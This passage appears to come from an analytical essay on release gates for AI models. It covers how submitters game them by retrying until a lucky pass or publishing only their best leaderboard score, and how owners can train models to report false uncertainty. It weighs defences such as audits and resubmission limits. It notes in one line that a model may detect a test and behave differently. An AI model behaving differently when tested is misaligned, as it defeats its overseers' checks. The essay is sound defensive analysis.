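Suppose a gate has a 5% chance of releasing an unacceptable candidate each time it is submitted. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one false release in ten tries is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The same applies to human review. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing the fault and doesn't know about earlier refusals, at least one of three reviewers will approve the candidate about 66% of the time. These chances are lower when the tries are not independent, for example because a fault shows up in every run.

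People do rerun automated checks when they dislike the result. Maipradit, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Repeated Builds During Code Review*, examined ten years of code changes at OpenStack, an open-source cloud project where developers can repeat the automated tests by posting "recheck". In 55% of the code reviews with at least one failed test run, developers repeated the tests without changing the code. Of the versions they retested after a failure, 42% ended with a pass.

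Many of those first failures were probably false alarms from unreliable tests, and the code still needed human approval, so the 42% is not a rate of false releases. It is more worrying that developers repeated the tests on 26% of versions that had failed but only 3% of those that had passed every time, because repeating tests this way corrects false blocks but not false releases. The repeats also used about 187 years of computing time in total.

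Developers of AI models have had similar opportunities on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the copies, so a company that publishes only the higher score can improve its rank by luck.

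Limiting the number of tries reduces this advantage but may not discourage weak submissions. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models authors who choose between a prestigious conference and a safe alternative. Suppose the conference is worth three times as much as the alternative, and each round of delay reduces the value of either by 30%. By the paper's formula, an author who knows their submission's quality should keep submitting it as long as it has more than a 13% chance of acceptance each time. A submission just above that threshold needs nearly eight tries on average, which is why borderline papers take up so much of reviewers' time.

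Zhang and colleagues prove that a cap on submissions doesn't change which papers these authors send in, only how soon they stop resubmitting them. With a cap of three, the borderline paper has about a 34% chance of acceptance, whereas it would eventually be accepted without a cap. Raising the standard discourages authors from submitting the weakest papers, but the papers they still submit can need more attempts. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of academic publishing, resubmitted papers had been rejected more times before acceptance when standards were stricter.

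A release team can instead make repeated attempts less independent by keeping the evidence from earlier ones. In the peer-review simulations, attaching past reviews to a resubmission reduced the workload, though sometimes only slightly, without lowering quality. For the retailer, new test results for an unchanged candidate should add to the earlier results, never replace them. A reviewer should also see why the previous reviewer refused the candidate.

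The alternative is to make the standard stricter to account for the extra tries. The retailer's earlier rule released a candidate after 300 harmless answers, so a candidate with a true harm rate of 1% had about a 5% chance of release. To keep that chance at 5% over ten tries, each try would need 528 harmless answers. Unlimited retries would therefore burden honest submitters too, since an acceptable candidate with a harm rate of 0.5% would pass a given try only 7% of the time, compared with 22% before.

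The team also has to define what counts as a new candidate. A retrained model needs new tests, but submitters shouldn't automatically get a new set of attempts for it. Checkpoints from one fine-tuning job, or models trained on the same data with a different random seed, should share one allowance. Submitters who show what they changed to fix the fault can have another allowance.

### Owners who manufacture uncertainty

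*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model's owner could use deferral to disguise a refusal. A lender could train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while still predicting correctly, then send those applicants through a long review and blame the model's uncertainty.

In one test on loan data, the group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of all cases. The model's accuracy for this group was about 94% both before and after the manipulation, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

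A calibration check can reveal the problem because it compares confidence with accuracy. If a model is right 94% of the time about a group but reports much lower confidence, that low confidence does not reflect real uncertainty. In the loan test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points across all cases, but it was 11 points in the confidence range that the manipulation targeted. An auditor who looked only at the average might have missed the manipulation.

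The auditor must also know that the reported confidence comes from the model in use. Confidential Guardian establishes this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the owner prove a calculation is correct without revealing the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model but more than five minutes for an image model. A company auditing its own gate could give the auditor access to the model instead.

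For a release gate, the check compares p with the outcomes of each submitter's candidates. Suppose the gate gives eight candidates from one company a p of 0.4 and defers them all, and an independent review finds all eight acceptable. If the estimates were right and the candidates independent, this would happen only 1.7% of the time. That justifies an investigation but doesn't prove intent, since the gate may be poorly calibrated for an unfamiliar type of product. Rabanser and colleagues give the same warning about their test. They also found that detection becomes unreliable when the auditor's data include too few cases from the affected group.

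Calibration checks can't detect an owner who creates real uncertainty by testing one submitter's candidates less thoroughly. If the gate has results from 40 test conversations instead of 400, its uncertainty is justified and its p may be perfectly calibrated. The auditor should therefore also compare test counts and waiting times across submitters. Requiring the owner to approve each candidate or give a reason for refusal by a set deadline would make indefinite delay harder.

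### Comparing the defences

No single defence covers all these motives, and each imposes some cost on honest submitters or on the gate's owner.

| Defence | What it mainly prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A charge or delay for deferred candidates | Weak candidates aimed at lenient reviewers | Discourages unusual but acceptable candidates |
| Random review of clear passes | Superficial changes to reach a clear pass | Reviewers' time, and false accusations |
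| Limits on resubmission | Release by luck | Good candidates that fail by chance |
| Fresh test sets | Tuning to known questions | Writing new tests, and scores that are harder to compare |
| Reserved reviewer time | One team filling the queue | Longer waits when reserved time goes unused |
| Deferral rates published by team | Habitual borderline submissions, and biased owners | Misleading comparisons between small teams |
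| Secret exact thresholds | Submissions aimed just past a threshold | Less accountability, and sometimes more errors |

**Penalties for deferral.** In the extended model, a submitter with an unacceptable candidate expects to gain at most 0.3 from deferral when reviewers miss 30% of faults. A penalty of 0.3 for every deferral would remove that gain, but it would also apply to acceptable candidates. The team could instead impose a penalty of 0.43 only when reviewers block the candidate, which would be enough because unacceptable candidates would incur it 70% of the time. If reviewers wrongly block 10% of acceptable candidates, the average penalty for an acceptable candidate would be only 0.043. The penalty could be a wait before the next submission, which suits a routine update better than an urgent repair.

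Submission may also be too cheap. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models drug companies that know how good their products are and choose whether to run a trial. A drug no better than existing treatments has about a 5% chance of passing a test at the usual 5% threshold, so testing it pays only if approval is worth more than 20 times the cost of the trial. A fine-tuned model may cost so little to submit that this condition is easy to meet. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) likewise warns that companies may exploit a regulator that ignores their profit motive.

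Hossain and colleagues also find that a company with a drug it knows to be worse than existing treatments is best off running the smallest trial allowed, if it runs one at all. So the gate's owner, not the submitter, should decide how many tests to run. But higher costs can keep out good products that earn little, such as drugs for rare diseases. A small team with a useful but unprofitable model could have the same problem.

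Random audits of clear passes can deter manipulation as well as measure errors, but deterrence may require many more audits. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) presents a model in which people stop cheating when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught is at least as large as the gain from cheating. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a loss of 0.6 or misreport assets at a loss of 0.2, and being caught means a loss of 2. Misreporting therefore gains the applicant 0.4, and a 20% chance of detection is enough to prevent it.

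Suppose a team could make an unacceptable candidate look like a clear pass with effort worth a quarter of a release, and the penalty for being caught were worth two releases. The team would gain 0.75 of a release, so the chance of detection must be at least 37.5% to remove the incentive. If reviewers find 70% of such faults, they must check 54% of clear passes. When the gate releases 64% of 40 daily candidates, that is about 14 reviews a day, but the retailer's reviewers can do only 10. An audit rate of 10% may be enough for measurement, but the penalty would then have to be worth nearly 11 releases to deter the team.

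Harsher penalties therefore save reviewers' time, but they also harm people whom reviewers wrongly accuse. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a company that ignores this harm prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts it prefers milder penalties and more checks. Once there are enough checks to deter cheating, more checks only add false accusations. A release team should reserve penalties for clear evidence of misrepresentation, since an honest team can also submit a candidate with a hidden fault.

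The theory is less settled when reviewers can make mistakes. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies but leaves noisy verification as an open problem. According to *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), the best policy is simple when everyone above a threshold succeeds, as at a release gate, but harder to find when submitters compete for a fixed number of places.

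**Fresh tests.** New questions stop a submitter from training on the old ones, but the submitter can still train for the test's style. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a similar benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Fresh tests also give a resubmitted candidate another independent chance to pass, so the team should combine them with a limit on tries. They don't help if the model detects the test and behaves differently.

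If the gate narrows its deferred region when the queue is long, one team's surge of submissions can change the verdicts on everyone's candidates, including its own. Reserving review time for each team prevents this but makes the reviewers less flexible. If the retailer split its capacity of 10 reviews a day equally between two groups that each had four deferred candidates a day, the mean time to a decision would rise from half a day to a full day. Capping how much of the queue one team can occupy would probably waste less time.

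Publishing each team's deferral rate can help identify submitters who aim for deferral. If the gate usually defers 20% of candidates, a team with 10 deferrals in 20 submissions stands out, since chance alone would produce that many only about 0.3% of the time. Eight in 20 is much weaker evidence, because with 20 teams, at least one would reach eight by chance nearly half the time. A team that builds unfamiliar products will also have more deferrals for good reasons. Publishing the share of deferred candidates that reviewers later approved makes the rates more informative, and can also expose an owner who keeps deferring acceptable candidates.

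Keeping thresholds secret makes it harder for submitters to aim for the edge of the deferred region, but it can also hurt honest submitters, who don't know what to improve. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the increase in the classifier's errors caused by secrecy the "price of opacity" and gives conditions under which it is positive.

Partial disclosure can work better than full disclosure or secrecy. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to imitate them. Suppose imitation takes effort worth 75% of the value of passing. An unqualified submitter who knows exactly what to imitate will do it, but one who thinks it has only a 50% chance of working will not. The retailer could publish its test categories and its definition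 of an unacceptable candidate, but keep the questions and exact thresholds private.

Auditors should be able to see the thresholds even if submitters cannot, because an owner who can change them unseen can also cause deferrals on purpose. Secrecy from submitters also does not last, since every verdict reveals something about where the thresholds are. It is therefore a poor substitute for careful review, which reduces what submitters can gain from the deferred region even when they know where it is.
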